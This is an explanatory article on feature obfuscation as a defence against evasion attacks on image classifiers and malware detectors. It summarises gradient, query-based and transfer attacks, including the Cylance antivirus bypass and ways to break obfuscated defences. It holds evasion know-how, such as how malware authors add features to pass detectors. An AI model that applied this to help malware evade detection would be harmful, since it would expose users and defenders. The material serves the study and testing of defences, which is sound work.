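# Feature obfuscation as a defence against evasion attacks on classifiers, and its effect on accuracy and interpretability

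## What is feature obfuscation, and what is it meant to stop?

Feature obfuscation is a defence against evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes an input so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. The defender transforms the measurements that describe an input before the classifier receives them, by compressing them, deleting some at random or scrambling them with a secret key. An attacker who cannot tell which measurements matter should then find it harder to work out which changes would succeed. Researchers have proposed such schemes since at least 2016, mainly for image classifiers and malware detectors.

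Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) used the name "feature obfuscation" in a short paragraph of *LEMNA*, a paper on explaining the decisions of security classifiers. The inventors of these schemes mostly use other terms, such as "data transformation" or "randomization". The Australian National University did use the name for a project, *Input Feature Obfuscation*, which ran from November 2020 to February 2021 as part of a programme of Australia's intelligence and defence science agencies. The project's leaders worried that someone could buy a product, feed it data and learn from the outputs how to defeat the model inside. They found little published work on preventing this.

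### Classifiers, features and evasion

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, x, describing something and returns a category. Each number is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, or a 1 or 0 for whether an app sends text messages. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels on a set of examples.

A made-up detector of malicious phone apps is enough to show the parts. It has six yes-or-no features, each with a weight.

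| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sends SMS | +2 |
| Reads contacts | +1 |
| Runs root commands | +3 |
| Plays music | −1 |
| Shows maps | −1 |
| Has a settings page | −2 |

The detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above 2. A malicious app might send texts, read the contact list, run root commands (which give it full control of the phone) and have a settings page. It scores 2 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 4, so the detector flags it. Its author then adds a music player and a map. The score drops to 2, which is not above 2, so the app passes, though it still does all the same harmful things.

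In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes a set of these attacks on Drebin, a detector that examines Android apps on the phone itself, without running them.

The toy app's author only added things. In *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) limited the attacker in their malware experiments in the same way. The attacker could change a feature from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, because removing behaviour from a malicious program might stop it from working.

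To choose music and maps, the author had to know which features lower the score. In general that information is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. For a weighted sum the gradient is simply the list of weights, (2, 1, 3, −1, −1, −2). A neural network has no such fixed list, since the effect of one feature depends on the others, but an attacker who holds the network can compute the gradient at any given input with backpropagation, the routine that also serves to train it. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, then takes a single step. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, write it as

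x̃ = x + η · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where J measures how wrong the classifier's answer is when the true class is y, ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the input, and η is the size of the step. Every pixel moves by the same small amount η, up or down, whichever makes the answer worse.

On images, the change can be invisible. *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a well-known case in which a network recognises a panda with 60% confidence but, after a tiny perturbation, labels what looks like the same picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. Apps are harder to alter in this way. If the toy features could take any value, the shortest route to the threshold would run parallel to the weights and have length 2/√20, about 0.45. But an app either plays music or does not, so the attacker has to add whole features.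 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), cites work on network security in which attacks built for continuous data such as images produced examples that could not exist.

An attacker who doesn't have the classifier can train a surrogate, their own model for the same task, and use its gradients to craft an input that fools it. That input often fools the target too, which researchers call transfer. The surrogate also gives the attacker more detail than the target does. Wang and colleagues point out that a malware detector usually returns only "malicious" or "benign", whereas a surrogate gives a continuous score and shows which features drive it.

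It is unclear how many real attackers use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than following gradients. A defence that makes gradients hard to use would not obviously have hindered them.

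### How much the attacker knows

Whether hiding features helps depends on how much the attacker already knows, which is usually divided into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture and any defence it uses. In the toy case, this is someone with the table of weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the answers, like an app author who uploads version after version to see which ones the detector flags. A grey-box attacker is anywhere between the two, and might know, for example, that the detector is a weighted sum but not know the weights.

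NIST notes that studies of grey-box attacks commonly assume that the attacker knows the feature representation, meaning how a raw file becomes a list of numbers. Feature obfuscation is an attempt to make that assumption false. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that research on adversarial inputs tends to assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can set the classifier's input features directly. This is true for pixels, but in malware detection or language modelling the features can be hard to reverse-engineer even when nobody has tried to hide them.

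Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box attacks in different places. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) presents a defence that depends on a secret key. It defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and the data and sees the classifier's outputs, but does not know the defence's parameters. Carlini and colleagues would still count a test against this attacker as white-box, provided the secret is small and of the right kind. Bhagoji and colleagues add settings in which the attacker has the training data but does not know that there is a defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, because resisting one is the bare minimum and gives no indication of how the defence will fare later. They want defences tested against adaptive attacks,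 which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Any figure for the strength of an obfuscation scheme should therefore be reported together with what the attacker knew.

### The definition

Write x for the raw features, the ones a person could name. The defender picks a transformation T and deploys the classifier

f(x) = g(T(x)),

where g is a classifier trained on transformed data. The numbers in T(x) are the obfuscated features, and they may have no plain meaning. Bhagoji and colleagues set out the procedure for the case where T is a matrix B. Choose B by looking at the training data; multiply every training example by B; train a new classifier on the products; from then on, multiply each incoming input by B before classifying it. In the version of Taran and colleagues the transformation also takes a secret key k, which gives f(x) = g(T(x, k)).

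Existing schemes fall roughly into three families. Compression replaces the raw features with a smaller number of combinations of them. Bhagoji and colleagues do this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Random deletion sets randomly chosen features to zero, so the attacker cannot rely on any one feature reaching the classifier. Keyed scrambling puts the features in an order only the defender knows. For example, Taran and colleagues shuffle the pixels of an image.

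Shuffling is the easiest to see on the toy detector. Suppose the secret order is maps, root, SMS, settings, contacts, music. The weights inside g are then −1, +3, +2, −2, +1, −1. Somebody who steals g without the order learns that switching on inputs 1, 4 and 6 lowers the score, but not that those inputs stand for maps, a settings page and music. Shuffling does not change the scores, so the malicious app from before still gets a 4.

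Wang and colleagues, in their paper on non-invertible transformations, say the attacker should no longer be able to examine which features matter. In their other 2016 paper, they turn this aim into three requirements for the transformation T. First, T should be non-differentiable, so that backpropagation cannot carry the gradient from the classifier's answer back to the raw features. Second, T should be too hard to invert, because an attacker could otherwise compute the gradient as far as T(x), decide what change to make there, and run T backwards to find an input that produces it. Third, T should preserve the distribution of the data, so that similar inputs stay similar. A hash function such as MD5, which turns any file into a short and seemingly random string, meets the first two requirements but ruins the classifier, because nearly identical apps get unrelated strings and the classifier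 has nothing left to learn from.

The scheme in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does not fit the definition, because it applies T only when the classifier is used, not during training. It resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros, at random positions, to 331 pixels a side. There are 12,528 possible patterns, and the system picks one at random for each image. The network g was trained on ordinary images and was not retrained for the defence.

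### The paragraph in LEMNA

LEMNA explains individual classifier decisions. It fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input, then uses that model to identify the few features that mattered most. Guo and colleagues tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. Their discussion of limits includes a paragraph on feature obfuscation.

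"LEMNA: Explaining Deep Learning based Security Applications" describes feature obfuscation as a recently proposed way to make adversarial attacks harder by obscuring a classifier's input features. It reports that these methods were not yet widely used, "possibly because feature obfuscation often degrades classifier accuracy". LEMNA, the paper's method for explaining a classifier's decisions, is useful when a person can interpret the features, so it does not apply directly to a classifier trained on obfuscated ones. A developer who has a mapping between the raw and obfuscated features can still translate LEMNA's output into terms a person understands.

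Guo and colleagues ran no experiment on obfuscated features, gave no example of a mapping and cited no figures on use or accuracy. Their explanation for low use is a guess, as their word "possibly" indicates, and the three papers they cite for the methods report only small losses of accuracy.

Those papers are their references 8, 67 and 70. Number 8 is by Bhagoji and colleagues, cited under an earlier title about dimensionality reduction as a defence against evasion attacks. Number 67 is the paper by Wang and colleagues with the three requirements for T, then titled *Learning adversary-resistant deep neural networks*. It compresses the data with locally linear embedding, which describes each example by its nearest neighbours. Number 70 is by Xie and colleagues, whose method randomly resizes and pads the input. Two of the three methods compress the data, one randomises it, and none uses a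 secret key. The phrase "trained on obfuscated features" fits only the two that compress. Wenbo Guo and Xinyu Xing co-wrote both number 67 and LEMNA, so the remark that these methods are not widely used also applies to one of their own.

In the same discussion section, Guo and colleagues admit that an attacker could use LEMNA to look for a classifier's weak points. They compare it to fuzzing tools, which send software many odd inputs to expose bugs. Criminals can use those tools too, but Guo and colleagues argue that the software industry is still better off with them. But an explanation of the toy detector's decision would list the features that raised or lowered the score, which is just what the author of the malicious app was after. Feature obfuscation tries to keep that list from the attacker, and the mapping would still let the developer see it.

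### What may stay secret

Security engineers distrust protection that depends on hiding how a system works. Their standard is Kerckhoffs's principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *Sitatapatra* (2019) follows this principle in proposing to build keys into image classifiers. It gives the example of a camera maker that sells the same vision system to banks and to the mass market. The maker could give each bank its own key, but a separate key for every mass-market unit, which costs only a few dollars, would be impractical.

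Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning with two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. In their example, a defender who adds one fixed random vector to a network's output fails the second test, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual output.

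These tests give different results for each family of defences. Compression normally has no key, so anyone with the training data and the recipe can recompute the matrix B. The defence therefore has to hold up against attackers who know B, and Bhagoji and colleagues include such attackers in their tests. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for relying on obscurity, and they assume their own attacker knows the network's structure, data and training algorithm. But they also assume that this attacker works by calculating derivatives, and NIST lists several kinds of attack that need only the classifier's scores or labels. For randomised defences such as that of Xie and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues accept keeping the random values secret if the system draws them fresh each time and their distribution is public.

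A fixed key must be hard to discover. The shuffle in the toy detector has only 6! = 720 possible orders, few enough to try one by one, whereas a 28-by-28 image has 784!, far too many to search. But a large number of possible orders is not enough to protect the key. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who could read the output of T would easily discover it, so they assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip.

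### Two other meanings of "obfuscation"

"Obfuscation" also describes something attackers do, when malware authors rewrite their code so that analysts and scanners cannot easily read it. Both senses can be relevant to one system. For example, the PDF detector that Guo and colleagues explain has a feature for obfuscated JavaScript and treats its presence as a sign of malware.

Feature obfuscation is easily confused with "obfuscated gradients", a term Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* for a flaw in defences that leave the attacker without a usable gradient. The gradient may be missing or wrong because a step is non-differentiable, vary randomly between runs, or vanish or explode over a very long computation. Standard attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, although inputs that would fool it still exist. Nine defences accepted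 at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven of them relied on this effect, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

A defence can obfuscate features without obfuscating gradients, or the reverse. Principal component analysis hides the raw features behind combinations, but an attacker who knows B can still get the gradient of f by multiplying the gradient of g by the transpose of B. A network can instead take in plain pixels but hinder gradient calculations at a later stage. Still, the two kinds of defence overlap considerably. The non-differentiable transformation that Wang and colleagues called for obfuscates gradients by design, and the random resizing of Xie and colleagues was among the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of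 the resizing defence to 0% with an attack that accounted for the randomness and changed no pixel by more than about 3% of its range.

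## Can an attacker evade a classifier whose features are hidden?

An attacker can usually evade a classifier whose features are hidden. Hiding the features conceals how the classifier reaches its answer, but the attacker still chooses the input and often sees the answer, so they can test changes to the input and keep those that help. An attacker who cannot query the classifier can train a surrogate and rely on inputs that evade the surrogate to evade the original too. An attacker who has obtained the classifier and its transformation T, but cannot compute a gradient through T, can replace T with a differentiable approximation or, if T is random, average over its randomness.

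### Querying the classifier

The attacker who wrote the toy app does not need the table of weights. If the detector shows its score, the attacker can add a music player, see the score fall from 4 to 3, and keep the change. Adding a map lowers the score to 2, and the app passes. Secretly shuffling the six inputs makes no difference, because the detector does the shuffling after it receives the app. The search is harder if the detector returns only "malicious" or "benign". Adding the music player alone does not change that answer, so the attacker cannot tell that it helped.

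Researchers have automated this search. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe two versions for attackers who can see scores. One estimates the gradient. The attacker nudges the input by a small amount μ in a random direction u and computes

u · [J(f(x + μu)) − J(f(x))] / μ,

where J again measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Repeating this in many directions gives an approximate gradient of the whole classifier, transformation included. The other version skips the estimate and keeps the nudge if J rises. Square, an attack that works this way, had a 100% success rate against an undefended ImageNet classifier in their tests. It needed an average of 74 queries per image and changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range. Attacks that see only the label need thousands of queries.

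The same approach works on files. *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested PDF malware detectors with EvadeML, a program that searches for evasive files. It makes random variants of a malicious PDF, runs them in an isolated test machine to see which are still harmful, and uses the detector's scores to choose which to develop further. An attacker can use it without knowing the detector's features, training data or algorithm. EvadeML defeated three detectors, including one that had been revised partly to fix earlier weaknesses. However, when Tong and colleagues reduced the numerical features of one detector, PDFRate, to yes-or-no values, EvadeML no longer worked against it. The way a detector encodes its features can therefore affect even an attacker who doesn't know what they are, though this result comes from only one attack.

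A defender can also add random noise, so that the attacker cannot tell whether a score changed because of the altered input or by chance. The attacker can respond by submitting each candidate several times and averaging the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this with the Square attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, comparing one query per step with ten.

| Defence | Success, one query per step | Success, ten queries per step | Average queries per success |
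|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 56.8% | 82.7% | 48 → 1,829 |
| Noise on features inside the network | 58.9% | 71.6% | 49 → 3,539 |
| Noise on the output scores | 56.5% | 69.9% | 56 → 2,380 |
| Random scaling of the output scores | 36.3% | 42.5% | 10 → 362 |

The last row shows their own defence at its widest setting. They accept that enough repeated queries could cancel out its randomness. The defence also does little against attackers who look only at labels, because it never changes the predicted label.

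Defences that mislead the attacker in a fixed way are immune to averaging, but they can have other weaknesses. One such defence, AAA, bends the reported scores into a wave so that a search gets stuck in the dips. Dashtbani and colleagues had their attack reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress, and its success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a newer defence that pushes the attacker's search consistently off course, and reports that it holds up against both averaging and the reversing attack. But researchers designed those two attacks for other defences, and the newer defence may prove weaker against an attack designed for it, as AAA did.

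### Computing a gradient anyway

An attacker who holds g and can run T can always compute the classifier's answer. A non-differentiable T only blocks the way back, by backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real T forwards and then, on the way back, using the derivative of a smooth function that gives roughly the same output. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Many defences only clean up an image, so that T(x) is close to x. The stand-in can then be the function that leaves x unchanged, which gives

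∇ₓ J(g(T(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(g(z), y), evaluated at z = T(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

The same approach works when T(x) looks nothing like x, as in thermometer encoding, one of the defences they broke. This encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The classifier trains on these rows, and it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the inventors' own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden step from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes.

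Two of the three requirements that Wang and colleagues set for T do little to stop this attack. T can be non-differentiable, because the attack uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in, and it can be hard to invert, because the attack never inverts it. A hash would stop the attack, because no smooth function resembles it, but it would fail the third requirement, that similar inputs stay similar. A smooth function can probably imitate a transformation that meets that requirement. The attacker still has to know roughly what T does. If T is a secret shuffle, for example, leaving x unchanged would be a poor stand-in.

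If T is random, a gradient from a single run is unreliable, because the next run will use a different T. The solution is to average. Athalye and colleagues use a technique called Expectation over Transformation, which relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[J(g(T(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ J(g(T(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(g(Tᵢ(x)), y).

Here E is the average over all the transformations the defence might pick, weighted by probability, and T₁ to Tₖ are k random picks. Suppose the toy detector ignores each feature half the time. One run might give the gradient (2, 0, 3, 0, −1, 0), which hides the value of a music player or a settings page. Over many runs the average approaches (1, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1), which is half the true weights and just as useful to the attacker.

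Athalye and colleagues found that only ten runs per step gave useful gradients against a defence that switches off random units inside the network. Xie and colleagues had tested their random resizing against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They had called an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. The attack that averages over fresh random patterns brought accuracy to 0%, and Athalye and colleagues counted it as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

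Mostly with these two techniques, they broke seven of the nine defences they examined, all but Defense-GAN completely.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rewrites pixel values as rows of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | 0% |
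| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from neighbours | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more typical pixel values | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | 55% |

The figure for Defense-GAN comes from classifying handwritten digits, a much easier task than the others. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial inputs, was the stronger of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

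Later tests fit the same pattern. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that an attack combining a stand-in with averaging cut the accuracy of two older defences, JPEG compression and a random series of image transformations, to nearly zero on every model tested. The paper's own defence kept about 60% accuracy on one network against the same attack. But its inventors ran that test, and most of the defences in the table had also looked robust when their inventors tested them.

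### Changing a program instead of a list of numbers

These gradient attacks set pixels directly, whereas a malware author has to change a program and see what features result. Write φ for the step that turns a program p into its features, x = φ(p). The attacker may know that adding some change δ to x would fool the classifier, but an edited program p′ will generally give

φ(p′) = x + δ + η,

where η is a set of unintended changes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls these side-effect features. For programs, φ is usually neither differentiable nor invertible, so the attacker cannot work out exactly in advance how η will affect the score. The paper proves that a successful change to the features has to exist before a successful change to the program can, but its existence does not guarantee that anyone can write the program.

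Shu and Yan ran into both problems when they attacked Android malware detectors in *EAGLE*. One detector counted pairs of neighbouring instructions. Splitting a pair lowered one count but created two new pairs, which raised other counts. In one comparison, 10 of 350 malicious apps could not be rebuilt into working apps after editing.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the difficulty of turning feature changes into real network packets usually rules out direct use of gradient attacks. It adds that published attacks on such systems fail to check whether the altered traffic still does harm. Windows programs also limit what an attacker can change. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (2021), Sun, Wang and colleagues used 2,381 features for these programs,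 of which an attacker can safely change only 17, but those 17 were enough for their attack to work well against three of four detectors.

In preliminary experiments with one set of Android features, *PAD* (2023) found that side effects hardly weakened attacks. The paper also points out that attackers who edit the program itself and query the detector don't have to translate feature changes into a working program. Feature obfuscation adds a step to that translation, from T(x) back to x. This only hinders attackers who plan the attack in terms of features, so EvadeML's method of editing, testing and repeating stays the same.

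### Transfer to unknown features

A surrogate attack may need only one submission to the target, but the surrogate has to rely on cues similar to the target's. Hiding only some of the features may not prevent an attacker from building such a surrogate. PDFRate's designers documented only 135 of its 202 features, yet other researchers trained a surrogate using those 135. Tong and colleagues describe it as a close approximation, with about 99% accuracy. However, the researchers had the same training data as PDFRate, which a real attacker might not.

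The clearest evidence that the match between surrogate and target matters comes from image classifiers. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks using a pool of 181 classifiers, some ordinary and others with defences such as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with ordinary surrogates raised the average error rate of ordinary targets from 6% to 77%, but that of defended targets only from 12% to 15%. Using a defended surrogate of medium strength raised the defended targets' error rate to 21%. The largest drop in accuracy that any attack caused in defended targets was 4.6 percentage points with an ordinary surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one. A defence can therefore seem to resist transfer attacks only because the testers used the wrong kind of surrogate.

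Sun and colleagues tested whether their attack transferred to commercial products whose features they did not know. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision, to pick 75 features to add to malicious Android apps. They put the additions in parts of the apps that never run, so the apps still did the same harm. The attack cut detection rates by 91.75% on average across four detectors, but they had full knowledge of each one, so this white-box result is not evidence about hidden features.

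The effect was smaller against 60 commercial antivirus engines. On average, 33.69 engines caught the unaltered malware and 23.31 caught the altered apps. Picking the 75 features with simple counts, without any explanation method, lowered the average to 27.35, so more than half of the effect did not depend on knowing what drove a particular model's decisions. Some of the effect may have come from rebuilding the files, since many engines look for signatures of known malware.

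Shu and Yan tested what happens when the attacker has the wrong features. They created apps that evaded a surrogate trained on counts, such as how often an app calls each system function, and tried them on other classifiers. Against classifiers that used frequencies (each count divided by the total), the attack worked 58.6% of the time on average, ranging from about 20% to 98% depending on the features, the model and the dataset.

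When two classifiers used different kinds of features, apps that evaded one were more likely to evade the other if the features were closely related. Instruction pairs and the call graph, a map of which functions call which, both depend on individual instructions. Apps that evaded a classifier based on instruction pairs also evaded one based on the call graph 42% to 69% of the time when both used the same type of model. But apps made to evade either classifier succeeded no more than about 11% of the time against classifiers that counted calls to sensitive system functions.

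The unfamiliar features may not account for all of this protection, because the type of model can matter as much. When the surrogate and the target had the same features, apps that fooled a neural network fooled a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, only 8.4% of the time. Apps that fooled the random forest fooled the neural network 66.3% of the time. The tests were also small, with 47 malicious apps from one dataset and 71 from another.

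### A commercial product with hidden features

Cylance, a BlackBerry company (SC Media, *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware*), sold an antivirus product that judged Windows programs using a neural network with about 7,000 features. The company had obfuscated the product's code, encrypted the model, and stored the text strings the model looked for only as hashes. Researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber still worked out how the product turned a file into features, as they describe in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

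The researchers found that the product relied heavily on text strings inside a file. Adding text from a harmless program changed one hacking tool's score from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). The same method got all ten of the most common types of malware from May 2019 past the product, along with nearly 90% of a larger set of 384 samples. The researchers could do this without understanding most of the 7,000 features, because they had found one group that was both influential and easy to change.

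The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability record, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85% and the company's own figure of 50%. CERT judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case. On July 21, 2019, Cylance issued a patch that added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. CERT expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to evade the model, and thought the method used to recover Cylance's features would probably work on other security products. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable.

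Cylance's secrecy failed because the researchers had the product on their own machine and could study it for as long as they liked. Taran and colleagues assume a protected server or chip, which would prevent this, but antivirus software often has to run on the customer's computer.

### When hiding the features slows an attacker

Hiding features helps most when the attacker has no copy of the classifier, gets few queries and cannot guess which features it uses. Returning only labels also helps, because the attacker then needs thousands of queries rather than dozens, and a defender who runs the classifier on a server can limit queries. Fenaux and colleagues regard such limits as the main defence against query attacks. Shu and Yan assume an attacker can get around them by spreading queries over many machines, but neither paper tests its assumption.

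An attacker who cannot query the model has to guess whether it is defended, and Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much this uncertainty helps the defender. The attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate, and the defender chooses an ordinary or a defended model. For one attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates were as follows.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
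| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces the choice of model, the best option is a defended one. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, defended and ordinary surrogates work equally well, and the error rate is 36.07%, or 0.34 percentage points lower. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy lowered the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. Hiding the features themselves might help more, given how poorly Shu and Yan's apps transferred to classifiers that counted system calls, but Fenaux and colleagues did not study that.

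Some newer defences aim only to make attacks take more effort. *MOAT* (2026) protects image models from inputs designed to waste their computing power, using random transformations and a rounding step. It acknowledges that an attacker could average over the randomness, but counts the extra time this takes as a benefit. It also warns that too much randomness can reduce accuracy on normal images. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, saying that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection is convincing when the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can work undisturbed, but less so when every query passes through the defender's server. Against the three noise defences that Dashtbani and colleagues tested, averaging required roughly 40 to 70 times as many queries, which a defender might well notice.

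## Does compressing the features make evasion harder?

Compression can make a classifier harder to evade, even for an attacker who knows exactly how the compression works, because it can make some of the attacker's changes useless. But the clearest gains came with simple classifiers, and in fields such as spam filtering, using fewer features can give the attacker more ways to evade detection. Most of the experiments date from 2014 to 2018, and many used attackers who did not know about the defence.

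### Keeping the directions that vary most

An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the images vary a lot along some combinations of pixels and hardly at all along others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these combinations. The defender subtracts the average image from every training image, puts the results side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and factorises

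XXᵀ = UΛUᵀ.

Each column of U is a direction, and the matching number λ on the diagonal of Λ measures how much the images vary along it. The compression matrix B keeps the k directions with the largest λ. If an attacker changes an image x by δ, and δ lies entirely along discarded directions, then Bδ = 0 and B(x + δ) = Bx, so the classifier receives the same input as before.

Bhagoji and colleagues explain why removing those directions hinders an attacker. A direction along which the data barely vary can influence a linear classifier only if it has a large weight. Suppose two directions are equally useful, but typical inputs vary by 10 along one and by 0.1 along the other. To contribute equally, they need weights of 0.1 and 10. Moving an input by 0.2 then changes the score by 0.02 along the first direction and by 2 along the second. Dropping the second direction loses some information the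 classifier could use, but the attacker then has to change the input more to get the same effect.

They tested this on MNIST and on smartphone motion recordings, with 561 features, of people doing six activities such as walking and sitting. In the table, the attacker knows both B and the classifier. Attack success is the share of correct answers that the attack turned into errors without moving the input further than the stated distance. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The "optimal" attack calculates the smallest change that causes an error, which can be done exactly for a linear classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error in a neural network.

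| Data and classifier | Directions kept | Clean accuracy | Attack, distance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | Optimal, 0.5 | 99.0% → 19.8% |
| Digits, small neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | Carlini–Wagner, 1.0 | 65% → 29.5% |
| Digits, small neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | Carlini–Wagner, 1.5 | 90% → 63.8% |
| Motion, linear | 70 of 561 | 96.7% → 94.4% | Optimal, 0.5 | 77.3% → 48.3% |

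In the first row, robust accuracy rises from about 1% to about 73%. The paper's summary table gives the loss of clean accuracy for this row as 0.22 points, but its full list of accuracies gives 0.88. An attacker who did not know about the compression succeeded only 2% of the time at the same distance. Keeping B secret therefore hinders an attacker, but most of the fall in the attack success rate from 99% remained when nothing was secret.

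Results from a second method support this reading. "Anti-whitening" keeps the low-variance directions that PCA cuts off, but shrinks each in proportion to a power of its λ, so the classifier would need even larger weights to use them. It did slightly better than PCA. At a distance of 1.5, a one-step gradient attack succeeded 72.4% of the time against the undefended network, 39.2% with PCA and 34.4% with anti-whitening. Anti-whitening also kept more clean accuracy than PCA.

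The protection is modest in absolute terms. To cause errors on half the digits, an attacker had to alter images by a distance of 0.16 against the ordinary linear classifier and 0.95 against the one using compressed features. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.95 changes each pixel by about 3% of its full range, which a person might not notice. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the defence only marginally helped a convolutional network, a type that detects small patterns among neighbouring pixels. They suspect that PCA removes some of the local detail these networks use. The best digit classifiers of the time were convolutional, so a defender had to choose between the most accurate models and the full benefit of the defence.

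### Adding features into buckets

Feature hashing shrinks a long list of features by assigning each one to a bucket and adding up the contents. If h(i) is the bucket for feature i, the classifier receives

z_b = sum of xᵢ over all i with h(i) = b.

After compression, an attacker who changes one raw feature also changes the number that represents the other features in its bucket. Swapping one feature for another in the same bucket has no effect.

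We can group the six features of the earlier toy detector into three buckets. We assume that training on the bucket totals gives the weights below, and that the detector still flags any score above 2.

| Bucket | Weight | Malicious app | With music and maps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS, music | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contacts, settings | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Root, maps | +3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **3** | **8** |

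Adding a music player and a map got the app past the original detector. Here the same additions raise the buckets that also count texting and root commands, so the score climbs from 3 to 8 and the evasion backfires. Only the middle bucket lowers the score, and this app has already filled it, so an author who can only add features has no move left. (The detector pays for this in accuracy, since it cannot tell a music player from an app that sends texts.)

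Other apps would still evade detection. One that only runs root commands scores 3, and adding a settings page lowers its score to 2. Asking to read the contact list would work equally well, although that raised an app's score in the original detector. Hashing has removed two of the attacker's moves and created a new one. Which moves disappear depends on which features share a bucket, and an attacker who knows the hash function can work that out.

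### Hashing Android apps

Li, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *HashTran-DNN*, used a different kind of hashing to protect a neural network that detects Android malware. Their hashes do not add features together. The simplest one picks one of 13,596 yes-or-no features at random and returns its value. Picking K features in this way gives a small sample of the app, and repeating the process L times gives L samples, which the network takes as its input. If an attacker changes ε of the n features, the chance that a given sample stays the same is

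(1 − ε/n)ᴷ.

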